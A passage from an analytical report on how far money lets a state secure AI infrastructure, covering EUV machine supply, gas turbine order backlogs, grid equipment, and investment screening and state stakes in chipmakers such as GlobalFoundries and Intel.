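Even that many would not be enough for Terafab's long-term target. At 22 layers and 60,000 wafers per machine, making 300,000 processor wafers a month would take 110 machines. Memory needs fewer EUV layers, two to six according to the SemiWiki post, but making 700,000 memory wafers a month would add 24 to 70 machines.

ASML had included little of this demand in its internal forecasts because people at the company thought Musk's goals were too ambitious. Reports conflict on when the machines will arrive. On 20 October, Musk thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up their shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026). The Information later reported that delivery of at least one EUV machine had slipped from the end of 2026 to early 2027. Tim Culpan separately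 reported that the first delivery would be in mid-2027.

Delivery on any of these dates would be a considerable success for a company that has never made a chip. If Terafab ordered the machine in April 2026, it will have waited little more than a year, even though ASML was close to selling out. But an ordinary fab needs ten such machines, and Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* (2026) predicts that the first will sit idle for some time because the research fab near Austin will not be ready.

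The main fab is further off. Contractors had begun foundation work in Grimes County by September. SemiAnalysis expects construction to take 20 months, equipping the fab another 17, and increasing output to volume production six more. That would put volume production in mid-2030. Musk's target is late 2028, though he put "big error bars" on it.

Terafab has also found it harder to obtain know-how than machines. Intel is providing a manufacturing process for the processors, but Terafab has named no partner for the memory that would make up 70% of its wafers. It has asked TSMC about licensing a process, but a deal looks unlikely because TSMC insists on running any fab it is involved in and Musk wants his own companies to run Terafab. If the project falls behind, Tesla may have Intel make its chips instead.

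A state with the same budget might do worse. Terafab is an American project with an American process partner, Intel, and Musk's companies would buy the chips. A foreign government might lack such a partner, have too little domestic demand to keep a large fab busy, and face an export ban like the one that keeps EUV machines out of China. But governments have backed several of the new contract chipmakers of recent decades, and a state may be willing to lose money for longer than a private investor.

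### How far money can raise supply

ASML's changing plans are good evidence that supply responds to demand. In April 2026 the company expected to ship about 60 standard EUV machines that year and at least 80 in 2027, according to a SemiWiki post on its investor call. It could build at most 90 a year without more factory space, according to a Reuters analysis cited by Live in the Future. By July, ASML was studying how to build 110 in the same space, and by October it was considering about 122, more than a third above the supposed limit of 90.

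ASML also began to prepare for 110 machines before it had orders for them, because customers' forecasts were so strong. It has since agreed higher prices with its main customers. The increases will start to show in its results in 2027 and take full effect from 2028. They give ASML a reason to expand, but also mean that everyone waiting for the scarce machines will pay more.

A state could go further and pay for its machines years in advance. ASML made a profit of €5 billion in the third quarter alone, so it hardly needs the cash, but it cannot be sure customers will still want the machines once it has hired the staff and built the space to make them. A binding order for ten machines in 2030, with a large deposit, would remove some of that risk. The same offer would do much less for deliveries in 2027, when ASML will still be working in its existing clean rooms.

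ASML has good reason to want that certainty, because its forecasts have been wrong in both directions. It once planned to have capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, but SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* doubted there would be enough demand for that many. ASML shipped 48 in 2025, including High NA machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. In July 2025 it could not confirm that its sales would grow in 2026, according to CNA's *ASML warns it may not achieve growth in 2026, shares drop*. It now expects them to grow by about 36%.

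The outlook could reverse just as quickly. Janardan Menon, an analyst at the bank Jefferies, warns that trouble financing AI projects and a lack of power for data centres could hurt ASML's business. If private buyers cancelled or postponed orders, a state with steady funding could take their places in the queue. The large down payments make cancellation less likely, but a chipmaker may still prefer losing its deposit to paying for a machine it cannot use.

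Order books can also count the same demand more than once. Tesla plans to have both TSMC and Samsung make its AI5 chip, while Terafab prepares to make Tesla's later chips and Intel is a backup. Each manufacturer could order machines partly to serve Tesla, and ASML would receive several genuine orders even though Tesla will buy only one set of chips. Down payments do little to prevent this, because each chipmaker may intend to take its machines.

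The value of a backlog also does not show how long a particular buyer will wait. ASML had €38.8 billion of orders at the end of 2025, equal to ten to eleven months of its expected 2026 sales. But that company-wide figure combines products with very different queues, and a new customer for EUV machines in late 2026 would probably have to wait until at least 2028.

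## Order books for turbines, transformers and grid connections

Unlike ASML, gas turbine makers report their backlogs in gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity, so a buyer can compare the backlog with yearly production. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, or enough to power several large AI sites.

### The queue for large turbines

GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Power of Japan serve over 75% of the gas power projects under construction, according to RMI, an American energy research group. GE Vernova (2026), which publishes the most detail, told investors in July that it had 116 GW under contract, with 53 GW in firm orders and 63 GW in slot reservations. About 100 customers in 26 countries held these contracts, and data centres accounted for roughly 20% of the capacity.

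The total had reached 122 GW by the end of September, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026). GE Vernova expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year and at least 150 GW a year later.

According to Jaffe (2026), Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW in August and Mitsubishi had 35 GW of large turbines on order, compared with GE Vernova's 116 GW. But more than half of GE Vernova's total is reservations. Counting only firm orders, Siemens Energy has 69 GW and GE Vernova has 53 GW. Siemens Energy expected its total including reservations to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of its financial year in September, according to S&P Global. In June, it was "booked out" until its 2028 financial year, and its slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. Javier Cavada, who runs Mitsubishi Power's business in Europe, the Middle East and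 Africa, told S&P Global that the industry's order books were full through 2030.

Estimates of the wait differ, partly because they measure different things. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average at almost five years in 2025, up from about two in 2021. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites a report from a workshop at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which found that some large turbines now take more than five years. The US Department of Energy (DOE) gives a maximum of seven years.

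The Oak Ridge workshop report put worldwide turbine orders at about 103 GW in 2025, 72% more than a year earlier. The turbine makers helped to organise the workshop, and they benefit when customers believe they must order early. But a separate count by Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, gave a similar total of 100.3 GW, up from 58.2 GW, also a 72% rise.

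### How a slot reservation works

A power company needs a site, a fuel supply and a construction contractor before it can commit to a plant. Arranging these can take more than a year, and by then other buyers may have taken the factory's next free production slots. A slot reservation lets the company secure a place before it has made these arrangements.

The buyer pays a deposit for a production slot in a particular year. GE Vernova's customers have often put down 20% to 25% of the turbine contract price, its chief executive Scott Strazik said at a conference in March (GE Vernova 2026, transcript). Siemens Energy's customers typically pay 10% to 15% of a turbine's price to hold a slot for about six months, according to SupplyChainBrain's *AI Boom Has European Buyers Paying Extra to Secure Gas Turbines*. The practice began in the United States and has spread to Europe and the Middle East.

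The buyer then arranges the site, fuel and contractor. Once these are in place, the reservation becomes a firm order and the turbine enters the backlog. This takes six to 18 months at GE Vernova and six to 12 months on average at Siemens Energy. Siemens Energy's management described the reservation fee as a down payment that the customer loses if it does not buy the turbine, according to a transcript from Stock Alarm.

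The sums are small for a sovereign wealth fund. Strazik puts the full cost of a gas plant in the United States at $2,500 to $3,000 per kilowatt and GE Vernova's share at about a third. For a 1 GW plant, the company's equipment would therefore cost between $830 million and $1 billion. A deposit of 20% to 25% would be about $170 million to $250 million.

Public buyers may find it harder to follow procurement procedure than to pay. Many governments have to hold a tender before they buy, and production slots fill up while the tender runs. The German engineering consultancy Fichtner advises clients on fitting reservations into competitive bidding (*Ensuring Project Deadlines Are Met Through Timely Turbine Reservation*), so a buyer can do both if it plans for them.

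### Dividing the backlog by capacity

Since the third quarter of 2026, GE Vernova's factories have been due to produce 5 GW a quarter, or 20 GW a year. Dividing the contracts by that rate gives a first estimate of the wait:

116 / 20 = 5.8 years

This ignores the company's plans to expand. GE Vernova (2026) aims for 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output stays at 24 GW in 2029, the factories will produce the following between July 2026 and the end of 2030:

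10 + 20 + 24 + 24 + 30 = 108 GW

That leaves 8 GW for 2031, about three months' output, so the wait falls to 4.8 years. The table shows the same calculation for other dates. The calculation assumes that output was about 17 GW in 2026 and will stay at 30 GW after 2030, and that every reservation becomes an order.

| Date | GW under contract | Years at 20 GW a year | Years with planned expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
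| End of 2025 | 83 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| June 2026 | 116 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| September 2026 | 122 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| End of 2026 (company forecast) | 130 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| End of 2027 (company forecast) | 150 | 7.5 | 5.4 |

Even the last column can overstate the wait for a new customer. Some buyers choose late slots because their sites will not be ready sooner, which leaves gaps earlier in the schedule. In December 2025, GE Vernova (2025) expected to end the year with about 80 GW under contract but still had around 10 GW of slots open for 2029. Some reservations will also lapse, and a cautious buyer may hold slots with two makers for a single plant.

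A collapse in AI spending would free relatively few turbine slots. If every data centre customer had cancelled in June, GE Vernova's queue would have shrunk by about 23 GW and the wait would have fallen from 4.8 years to 4.0. The effect could be larger, because some of the power companies that hold the other 80% of the queue are buying turbines to supply data centres.

The ratio also leaves out the time between a turbine's delivery and its first electricity. Strazik said in July that commissioning a large turbine could take 18 months after it left the factory. Turbines shipped in 2030 and 2031 would therefore start generating in 2032 and 2033. Contractors are also scarce. GE Vernova counts a reservation as an order only once the customer has a firm schedule that covers the contractor and the gas pipeline.

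Part of the planned capacity may never go into new turbines, because by the mid-2030s the factories will have to use some of it to make parts for overhauls. GE Vernova has about 130 of its largest model running and expects 325 once it has delivered everything under contract. Each needs a major overhaul about every four years.

If Norland, the invented state from earlier, reserved a large turbine today, it could probably get it shipped in 2031 and have electricity from it in late 2032 or 2033. A fab begun at the same time in Europe or the United States could make its first wafers around the end of 2029, so Norland would need other power for about three years.

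### Why the makers expand slowly

The cast blades and very large rotor forgings are the slowest parts to increase, and they come from outside the turbine makers' own factories. In July, Strazik justified the planned increase for 2028 by pointing to castings and forgings that suppliers would deliver in 2027. Cavada, at Mitsubishi Power, said the bottleneck was the capacity of the whole supply chain, not demand or capital.

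The Oak Ridge report also lists shortages of the cobalt, yttrium, hafnium and rhenium used in heat-resistant alloys and coatings, and of people trained in precision casting, coating and repair. Many turbines from around 2000 are due for major overhauls, so their owners are competing with buyers of new turbines for the same parts and workers.

GE Vernova began hiring workers for its main factory, in Greenville, South Carolina, more than a year before the increase in output, so they could train beside experienced staff. It has agreed a labour contract that lets it schedule normal shifts at weekends, and it is installing about 400 new machines over 2025 and 2026. New machines take six to 12 months to reach planned output, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026).

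The makers are also wary of overbuilding. Noble recalls in Utility Dive that demand for turbines during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s came mostly from one sector, and the collapse left the industry with too many factories. The industry then had excess capacity for much of the past decade, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). Noble argues that today's demand is broader and will last longer. Yet Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment* cites a Bloomberg finding that a third to a half of the American data centres planned for 2026 would probably be delayed or cancelled, and the turbine shortage is one of the causes.

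High prices have nevertheless led manufacturers to expand supply. New gas contracts at GE Vernova cost 10% to 20% more than at the end of 2025 on a comparable basis. EPRI's figures show a steeper rise, from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, but they probably cover more than the turbine, since they are close to Strazik's estimate for an entire plant. In March, Strazik did not want to plan beyond 24 GW a year until he knew the maximum output of existing investments. Four months later he announced 30 GW, and by December he no longer treated that as the limit. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity through 2028. However, new capacity takes years to arrive, and an increase that GE Vernova decided on in 2026 will arrive in 2030.

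A state could not speed this up much by offering to finance a factory. GE Vernova is paying for its expansion with customers' deposits and has more cash than it is using. In the first half of 2026 it spent $1.4 billion on research and investment combined and returned about $4 billion to its shareholders. State money might help more further up the supply chain, at a foundry that cannot afford to double its casting capacity for a boom that may end.

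Wood Mackenzie forecast in February 2026 that waits should start to fall by 2027 as new capacity comes into use, but GE Vernova's own projections imply that its queue will grow to 5.4 years by the end of 2027. Both could be right, because Mitsubishi's expansion could shorten the industry's average wait while GE Vernova's queue grows, and that queue depends partly on how far ahead customers choose to commit. Since even Wood Mackenzie expected waits only to start falling by 2027, a state ordering now should plan for a wait of about five years.

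### How states fare as buyers

States and their power companies have secured turbines throughout the boom. Saudi Arabia made $14 billion of commitments to GE Vernova in 2025, about a third of them for new gas equipment, and customers in Qatar signed contracts in the second quarter of 2026. Siemens Energy will supply six turbines and 20 years of service for two plants in Oman. The plants will total nearly 2.6 GW and raise the country's generating capacity by almost 20% (Siemens Energy, 2026).

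Asian buyers have also secured turbines. GE Vernova commissioned a 1.6 GW plant in Vietnam in January and signed contracts for three more of the same size in March. Together, the four plants equal about 7% of the country's existing 90 GW of capacity. In Taiwan, the company has more than 10 GW of its large turbines running or on order, and Strazik links the island's need for more to TSMC's expansion. Advanced chip production therefore depends partly on turbines from a factory in South Carolina.

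A large combined-cycle plant also takes up less of GE Vernova's order book than its total capacity suggests. The company's totals leave out the steam turbine, which uses heat from the gas turbine's exhaust. One of the Vietnamese plants therefore counts as about 1 GW, or 5% of a year's output. By comparison, ten EUV machines for one fab would take about 12% of ASML's planned output for 2027.

These deals show the makers are willing to sell to states, but the sample is biased because companies announce the contracts they sign and don't mention customers who gave up or accepted a later date. More than half of GE Vernova's gas commitments are in the United States.

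States have some advantages in this queue. A Gulf government can supply its own gas, choose the site and issue the permits, which removes much of what delays a reservation. It can also promise to run the plant for decades, and both makers value the income from servicing it. Siemens Energy's management said it put long relationships with customers first and was not trying to maximise windfall profits. If so, a loyal national power company may get a better slot than a newcomer that offers more money.

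SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, shows what a rich newcomer can get. It has ordered just under 8 GW of turbines from GE Vernova for one site in Ohio, equal to 40% of GE Vernova's output in a year. It has already paid more than half of the contract's value and has a construction contractor. Deliveries will not increase much until 2028 and 2029. A large sovereign wealth fund could match those payments, but finding a contractor able to build on that scale may be harder. Strazik said that builders in Southeast Asia were discussing gas projects in other parts of the world, which would help states with few builders of their own.

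### Transformers, grid connections and reactors

A data centre that gets its power from a turbine also needs equipment to carry the electricity. In mid-2026, GE Vernova's grid business had unfilled orders for $41 billion of equipment and expected revenue of $14.5 billion to $15 billion for the year. At that rate, the orders amount to about 2.8 years of work. They include transformers, switchgear (the equipment that connects and disconnects circuits) and very long transmission projects, so the figure is a poor estimate of the wait for any one of them. But Larson, writing in the trade magazine POWER, describes lead times across the power industry as "measured in years".

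The shortage of grid equipment looks milder than the shortage of turbines. GE Vernova expects the price of its grid orders to rise by a high single-digit percentage in 2026, and it can increase output of some products quickly. It shipped about 9,000 units of one type of switchgear in 2025 and plans to ship about 10,500 in 2026. But demand still exceeds supply, and new orders in the second quarter were about 1.7 times revenue.

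American demand may also make transformers scarcer elsewhere. Until February 2026, the joint venture Prolec had the exclusive right to sell GE Vernova's transformers in North America. GE Vernova then bought the half of Prolec it did not own, which allowed its plants in countries such as Turkey and Indonesia to sell to North America. In the first half of the year, it took $800 million of American orders for those plants to fill. A government that buys from these plants now has to compete with American power companies and data centres. GE Vernova has also agreed to buy Trench, a maker of high-voltage grid equipment, for $9 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* (2026).

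The grid operator, not a foreign company, grants grid connections. A government can usually change the operator's rules or put a favoured project first, so a domestic connection is one of the few things on a state's list that it can award to itself. The state still has to build the lines, with the delays over land and permits that Marciniak describes, and moving one project forward pushes others back.

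A state that invests in data centres abroad has no such power. In parts of the United States, strained grids have led to halts on building new data centres, according to dpa-AFX. Data centres in Europe also face long waits for a connection, and some operators are considering building their own power plants to start sooner, which would move their demand from the queue for grid connections to the queue for turbines.

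Nuclear equipment is further off. GE Vernova is working in Ontario on its first small modular reactor, a design that relies heavily on factory-made parts. In late 2025 it signed a memorandum for up to $100 billion of such reactors in the United States, and it has been working with the American government on the sites and terms. By July 2026, it had reached early agreements with two more American customers. A memorandum is a much weaker commitment than an order, and GE Vernova describes these reactors as power for the next decade. A state could probably still be among the first customers, but it would bear the risks of a design with little operating record.

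### Substitutes for a large turbine

The quickest replacement is often a smaller turbine. Aeroderivatives, which are aircraft engines attached to generators, each produce 30 to 60 megawatts (MW). They can start running about six months after delivery, a year sooner than a large turbine. Noble gives a total lead time of 18 to 36 months for smaller turbines. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova's customers ordered 61 aeroderivatives and 52 large turbines. Many plan to run the smaller turbines first and bring in the large ones later.

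A state would need many of these machines to supply a big site. The table shows how many it would need for 1 GW, not counting spares.

| Machine | Output of each | Number for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Piston engine | about 10 MW | 100 |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30 to 60 MW | 17 to 34 |
| Older industrial turbine | 90 MW | 12 |

GE Vernova makes the older industrial turbines in Belfort, France, and gained another 2 GW of annual production capacity mainly by adding shifts. It has made more than 1,000, so the design is well proven, but they use more fuel per unit of electricity. That matters less in a country with its own cheap gas. Piston engines are even quicker to obtain, and once a large turbine arrives, they can replace data centres' emergency diesel generators.

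A government can also get more power from plants it already has by upgrading them. GE Vernova expects its upgrade business to grow by at least 50% over the rest of the decade. But upgrades use some of the same factories as new turbines, and Strazik warned in December that new turbines might sometimes take priority.

Solar panels and batteries avoid the turbine queue but require a much larger installation. If panels in a sunny country produce on average a quarter of their maximum output, supplying 1 GW around the clock would take 4 GW of panels. If the panels covered demand for ten hours a day, batteries would have to store 14 gigawatt-hours for the rest, before any allowance for losses or cloudy weather. Gulf states have the land, sun and money for this. They would still need the large equipment makers for some equipment, because a grid with a lot of solar power needs other machines to keep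 it stable. Saudi Arabia bought $2.5 billion of such machines from GE Vernova in 2025.

A state that Western suppliers refuse, or that cannot wait, could also look beyond the three large turbine makers to a company such as Dongfang Electric, which is owned by the Chinese state. The buyer would then depend on China for parts and repairs, much as Oman will depend on Siemens Energy for the 20 years of its service agreements.

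## The record of takeovers and stakes by states and sovereign funds

A state that does not want to wait for machines can try to buy a company that already has them. Abu Dhabi did this in 2009 and still controls GlobalFoundries, one of the world's largest contract chipmakers. Investors with Chinese state money tried to buy smaller technology companies, but several attempts failed because governments intervened. Both outcomes depended on investment screening, and the American system is the best documented.

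### How the United States screens a purchase

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its eight other members include the secretaries of defence, commerce and energy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), the committee can review any deal that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. It can also review some minority stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, so a state cannot avoid review just by keeping its stake below 50%.

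A review has up to five steps:

1. Filing. The buyer and seller usually choose whether to notify CFIUS. They must do so when a foreign government acquires a "substantial interest" in one of the sensitive companies, which the regulations set at 25% of the votes, bought by an investor at least 49% state-owned. They can send a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses in 30 days, or a full notice.

2. Review. CFIUS has 45 days to assess a full notice. It considers the threat from the buyer, the vulnerability of the business and the consequences for national security.

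3. Investigation. CFIUS takes up to another 45 days if it finds an unresolved risk or if a foreign government controls the deal. In extraordinary circumstances it can add 15 days.

4. Conditions. CFIUS can negotiate or impose measures to reduce the risk, and one agency then monitors whether the companies comply.

5. Presidential decision. If the risk remains, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide. Only the president can prohibit it.

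Without refiling, the longest route takes 120 days (45 + 45 + 15 + 15), which is short compared with the wait for a gas turbine. If the parties withdraw their notice and file again, the count restarts. In 2025, parties withdrew during the investigation in 58 cases, and most filed again.

Companies have good reason to file voluntarily. Once CFIUS clears a deal, it can reopen the case only in limited circumstances, according to its website. A deal that nobody reported stays open to review indefinitely.

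Outright refusals are rare. CFIUS received 207 full notices in 2025 and adopted conditions for 25 of them, or 12%. In seven cases the parties abandoned the deal because CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or because they rejected its conditions. Presidents have prohibited 11 deals since 1990, and the government ultimately did not enforce two of those orders. Four of the 11 deals involved semiconductors, and nine of the buyers had Chinese owners or backers.

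A buyer can sometimes bargain for permission, as Japan's Nippon Steel did after one of the two unenforced orders. President Biden prohibited it from buying U.S. Steel, but President Trump reopened the case and allowed the purchase in return for a national security agreement. Nippon Steel now shares control of U.S. Steel with the American government, which has some rights in the company under the agreement.

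The Treasury is also piloting a fast track for frequent investors, which should open early in 2027, according to The National's *US expects to roll out fast track foreign investment programme next year* (2026). Under the proposal, an investor would need to have filed at least three deals in the previous three years and have no significant ties to "adversary countries", as Mondaq's *Trump Administration Proposes CFIUS "Known Investor" Program* (2026) explains. A state making its first American purchase would therefore not qualify. Large Gulf funds could probably meet the filing requirement, but their dealings with China might count as significant ties.

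### The European and Japanese rules

In the European Union, each member state decides whether to allow a purchase on its territory. Under a 2019 regulation, governments and the European Commission share information and comment on one another's cases, but the Commission cannot block a deal. A revision that the EU institutions agreed on in December 2025 will require every member state to screen purchases in a common list of sensitive sectors, including semiconductors. The buyer of a company with plants in several member states may therefore need several permissions.

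Japan has a much lower threshold. Since 2020, foreign investors have generally had to notify the government before buying 1% or more of a listed company in a designated sector such as chipmaking. Passive investors can claim an exemption, but state-owned ones need accreditation from the finance ministry to do so. Without an exemption, an investor would have to give advance notice before buying even a stake in a Japanese chipmaker as small as Norway's 1.81% of TSMC.

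### How Abu Dhabi bought a chipmaker

GlobalFoundries began in 2009, when a subsidiary of Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, bought manufacturing operations from AMD, an American chip designer that no longer wanted to run fabs. The purchase included AMD's operations in Dresden and a site for a new fab in Malta, New York. GlobalFoundries' *Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2021), which it filed before listing its shares, gives this history. AMD kept a stake and gave up the last of it in March 2012, according to GlobalFoundries (2025).

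The timing was delicate because Congress had strengthened the screening law only two years earlier. It had acted out of concern about a plan by a company from the United Arab Emirates, the federation to which Abu Dhabi belongs, to buy the commercial operations of six American ports.

In 2010, GlobalFoundries combined with Chartered Semiconductor of Singapore, then the third-largest contract chipmaker by revenue. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, was the main seller. Five years later GlobalFoundries took over IBM's chip business, including fabs in New York and Vermont and more than 2,000 engineers. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business because it was keen to leave manufacturing. CFIUS cleared the deal in June 2015, eight months after the companies announced it (GlobalFoundries (2015)).

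Abu Dhabi found willing sellers because it bought from companies that were losing money on manufacturing or did not want to keep investing in it. The purchases also brought staff who knew how to run the plants. By 2020, GlobalFoundries had about 15,000 employees and 12 times its original capacity.

### Why GlobalFoundries left the leading edge

In 2017, GlobalFoundries was still trying to keep up with TSMC, Samsung and Intel. It was finishing the installation of its first EUV machine, and executives expected limited production of 7-nanometre chips by the end of 2018, according to IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*. In August 2018 the company suspended the 7-nanometre programme indefinitely and cut jobs.

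GlobalFoundries (2018) explained that fewer customers were moving to the most advanced processes and that it could earn more from specialised chips. AnandTech's *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development* adds that scale was also a problem, because the company had only one leading-edge fab, with a capacity of 60,000 wafers a month, and had to recover the cost of developing each new process from those wafers alone.

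Suppose a new process costs $2 billion a year to develop (an invented figure). Spread over 60,000 wafers a month, that adds about $2,800 to the cost of each wafer:

$2 billion / (60,000 × 12) ≈ $2,800

A rival making three times as many wafers would pay about $930 per wafer. GlobalFoundries would have to charge more than the rival or accept a lower profit. It could avoid this by building more fabs, but AnandTech put the cost of a large enough one at more than $20 billion, and the company would still need customers to fill it.

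Mubadala owned all of GlobalFoundries at the time and could have ordered it to continue, but according to AnandTech, it had already spent well over $20 billion and did not want to invest tens of billions more. GlobalFoundries had an EUV machine and experienced engineers, and it did not blame a foreign government or a supplier for its decision to stop. The obstacle was Mubadala's unwillingness to keep losing money in a market with few customers.

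The GlobalFoundries case is important evidence about the claim that money is enough. A state that wanted leading-edge chips for security of supply might have paid for several more years of losses and then owned a valuable asset when AI made advanced capacity scarce. The effort might also have failed, because GlobalFoundries had not yet produced 7-nanometre chips in volume and had licensed its previous process, at 14 nanometres, from Samsung.

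As an investment, GlobalFoundries has been disappointing. Mubadala lent it money between 2012 and 2016 and in 2021 converted the remaining $10.1 billion into equity without receiving any new shares. GlobalFoundries' *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) gives an accumulated deficit of $12.4 billion at the end of 2025, and the company has never paid a dividend. In March 2026, Mubadala owned 450.4 million shares, or 80.94%, and sold some of them at $42. At that price its holding was worth

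450.4 million × $42 ≈ $18.9 billion

That is less than it had spent by 2018, although the comparison leaves out the proceeds of earlier share sales.

The March sale was due to reduce Mubadala's stake in GlobalFoundries to about 77%. In May, Mubadala sold another $1.8 billion of shares, according to *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares for $1.8 Billion* (2026), a notice from Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that advised it. Mubadala still held a majority in October.

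That majority lets Mubadala elect the directors, but it has done little to secure Abu Dhabi's supply of chips. The company's fabs are in the United States, Germany and Singapore, whose governments could restrict exports in a crisis. The fabs also cannot make the processors for the most advanced AI accelerators.

### Japan pays for fabs in New York

In October 2026, GlobalFoundries announced that Japan would put up to $21 billion into two new fabs at the Malta site. The Korea Times' *Japan to invest up to $21 billion in two US chip factories* (2026) reports that the US government and Japanese interests will jointly own the fabs, although Japan will provide all the capital. GlobalFoundries will build and run the fabs and license its manufacturing technology to them.

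The money comes from a trade agreement in which Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, in projects that Trump chooses. In return, the American government lowered its tariffs on Japanese cars and other goods from at least 25% to 15%.

| Party | Contributes | Receives | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Up to $21 billion | Half of the free cash at first, 10% later | Whether to build the second fab, with its partners |
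| US government | No investment capital | Half of the free cash at first, 90% later | Which projects Japan funds |
| GlobalFoundries | Technology and staff | Fees for at least 20 years | Daily operations and relations with customers |
| Mubadala | No direct funding for the fabs | A majority share in GlobalFoundries' profits | Who sits on GlobalFoundries' board |

Free cash is the money left after the fabs' costs. The split changes once payments reach an agreed amount, which the companies have not disclosed. If the fabs generated $1 billion of free cash a year (another invented figure), Japan would receive $500 million a year at first. At that rate, Japan would need 42 years to recover $21 billion, and far longer once the split changed. This would be a poor bargain as a purchase of chip factories, so Japan's main aim was probably the lower tariffs.

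Japan also gets some industrial benefits. The first customers include Apple and the Japanese chipmaker Renesas, and some of the money will go to Japanese toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron. GlobalFoundries' chief executive, Tim Breen, wants to give American and Japanese customers priority, but the company has not yet decided how much each will get. Japan is therefore paying for the fabs before it has a published guarantee of their output.

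GlobalFoundries broke ground on the first fab on 13 November. It should cost about $10 billion, supported by $570 million in New York State incentives, and should open in 2029 and add 900,000 wafers a year (GlobalFoundries (2026)). The second would be about the same size. The partners will decide before the end of 2028 whether to build it, and will go ahead only if demand is strong enough (Dina (2026), *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%*). Both fabs are for chips used in cars, industry and communications, so they would do little for a country that lacks AI accelerators.

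Another contract, a $2 billion agreement with TSMC, brings GlobalFoundries closer to AI. GlobalFoundries will make silicon interposers, the thin pieces of silicon that connect processors and memory in advanced packaging. GlobalFoundries (2026) expects volume production to begin in the first half of 2028. Mubadala's company will then supply part of the packaging process that TSMC dominates, but TSMC will still decide who gets the finished packages.

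### States that bought at home

The American government also obtained a stake of about 1% in GlobalFoundries in July, when it awarded the company $300 million to develop chips that carry data with light, according to The Circuit's *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries secures $300M U.S. funding for AI chip technology* (2026). GlobalFoundries issued 9.9 million shares to the government in September. A further 4% under a separate agreement in October will bring the total to about 7%. This is far too little to outvote Mubadala, but the government can also influence the company through subsidies, export controls and CFIUS.

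Intel was the model for these stakes. In August 2025, the American government agreed to take 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, using subsidies it had awarded but not yet paid out. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% at a fixed price, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51%. The warrant gives Intel's shareholders a reason to keep the factories, because a sale could dilute their holdings.

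The Commerce Department later sought equity from other companies it funded. In December 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a startup developing a new light source for EUV machines. A foreign state would find this approach hard to copy, because the companies accepted the American government as a shareholder along with its subsidies.

Japan went further and bought an entire supplier. In 2024, the state-backed Japan Investment Corporation acquired JSR for about ¥900 billion. JSR is a leading maker of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers put on wafers, including those for EUV machines. The buyer and the company were both Japanese, but the offer started months late because JSR did business in China, whose competition authority had to approve the deal.

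In the same year, the French state-owned power company EDF bought General Electric's nuclear steam turbine business, which makes the turbines that turn a reactor's steam into electricity. The French company Alstom had owned the business until it sold its energy operations to General Electric in 2015, so France needed a foreign company's agreement to regain this manufacturing capacity. EDF completed the deal in May 2024, more than two years after it was announced.

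### Returns without control

A financial investor can buy part of a modern fab without gaining any power over its production. In 2024, funds managed by the American investment firm Apollo paid $11.2 billion for 49% of a joint venture linked to Fab 34, Intel's plant in Ireland, which makes processors using two of the company's recent manufacturing processes. Intel kept the other 51% and continued to run the fab.

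In 2026, Intel agreed to buy the stake back for $14.2 billion, Verdict reports. Apollo's gain was therefore

(14.2 − 11.2) / 11.2 ≈ 27%

before any payments it received in between. Intel explained the buyback by its stronger finances and by growing demand for its processors in AI work. A sovereign wealth fund in Apollo's place would have made an excellent return. But a state that wanted chips would have given up its share of the fab just as the chips were becoming more valuable.

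Data centres offer a similar kind of investment. In October 2025, MGX, an AI investment company from Abu Dhabi, and a group of American investors agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers in a deal that valued it at about $40 billion. Aligned had more than 5 gigawatts of capacity in operation or planned in the Americas. It rents buildings and power to technology companies, which install their own computers. MGX would therefore share control of the buildings with its partners but would not control the accelerators inside them, which the tenants would keep.

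### Deals that governments stopped

In 2016, the Chinese investment fund Grand Chip offered about €670 million for Aixtron, a German maker of machines that deposit thin films on wafers. The German government approved the sale, then withdrew its approval and reopened its review. In December, President Obama prohibited Grand Chip from buying Aixtron's American business, and the whole offer lapsed. Because part of the company was in California, the deal depended on American as well as German approval.

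The next year, Trump blocked the $1.3 billion sale of Lattice, an American maker of programmable chips, to Canyon Bridge. Canyon Bridge was an American investment firm with money from the Chinese state, and using a local intermediary did not prevent the block.

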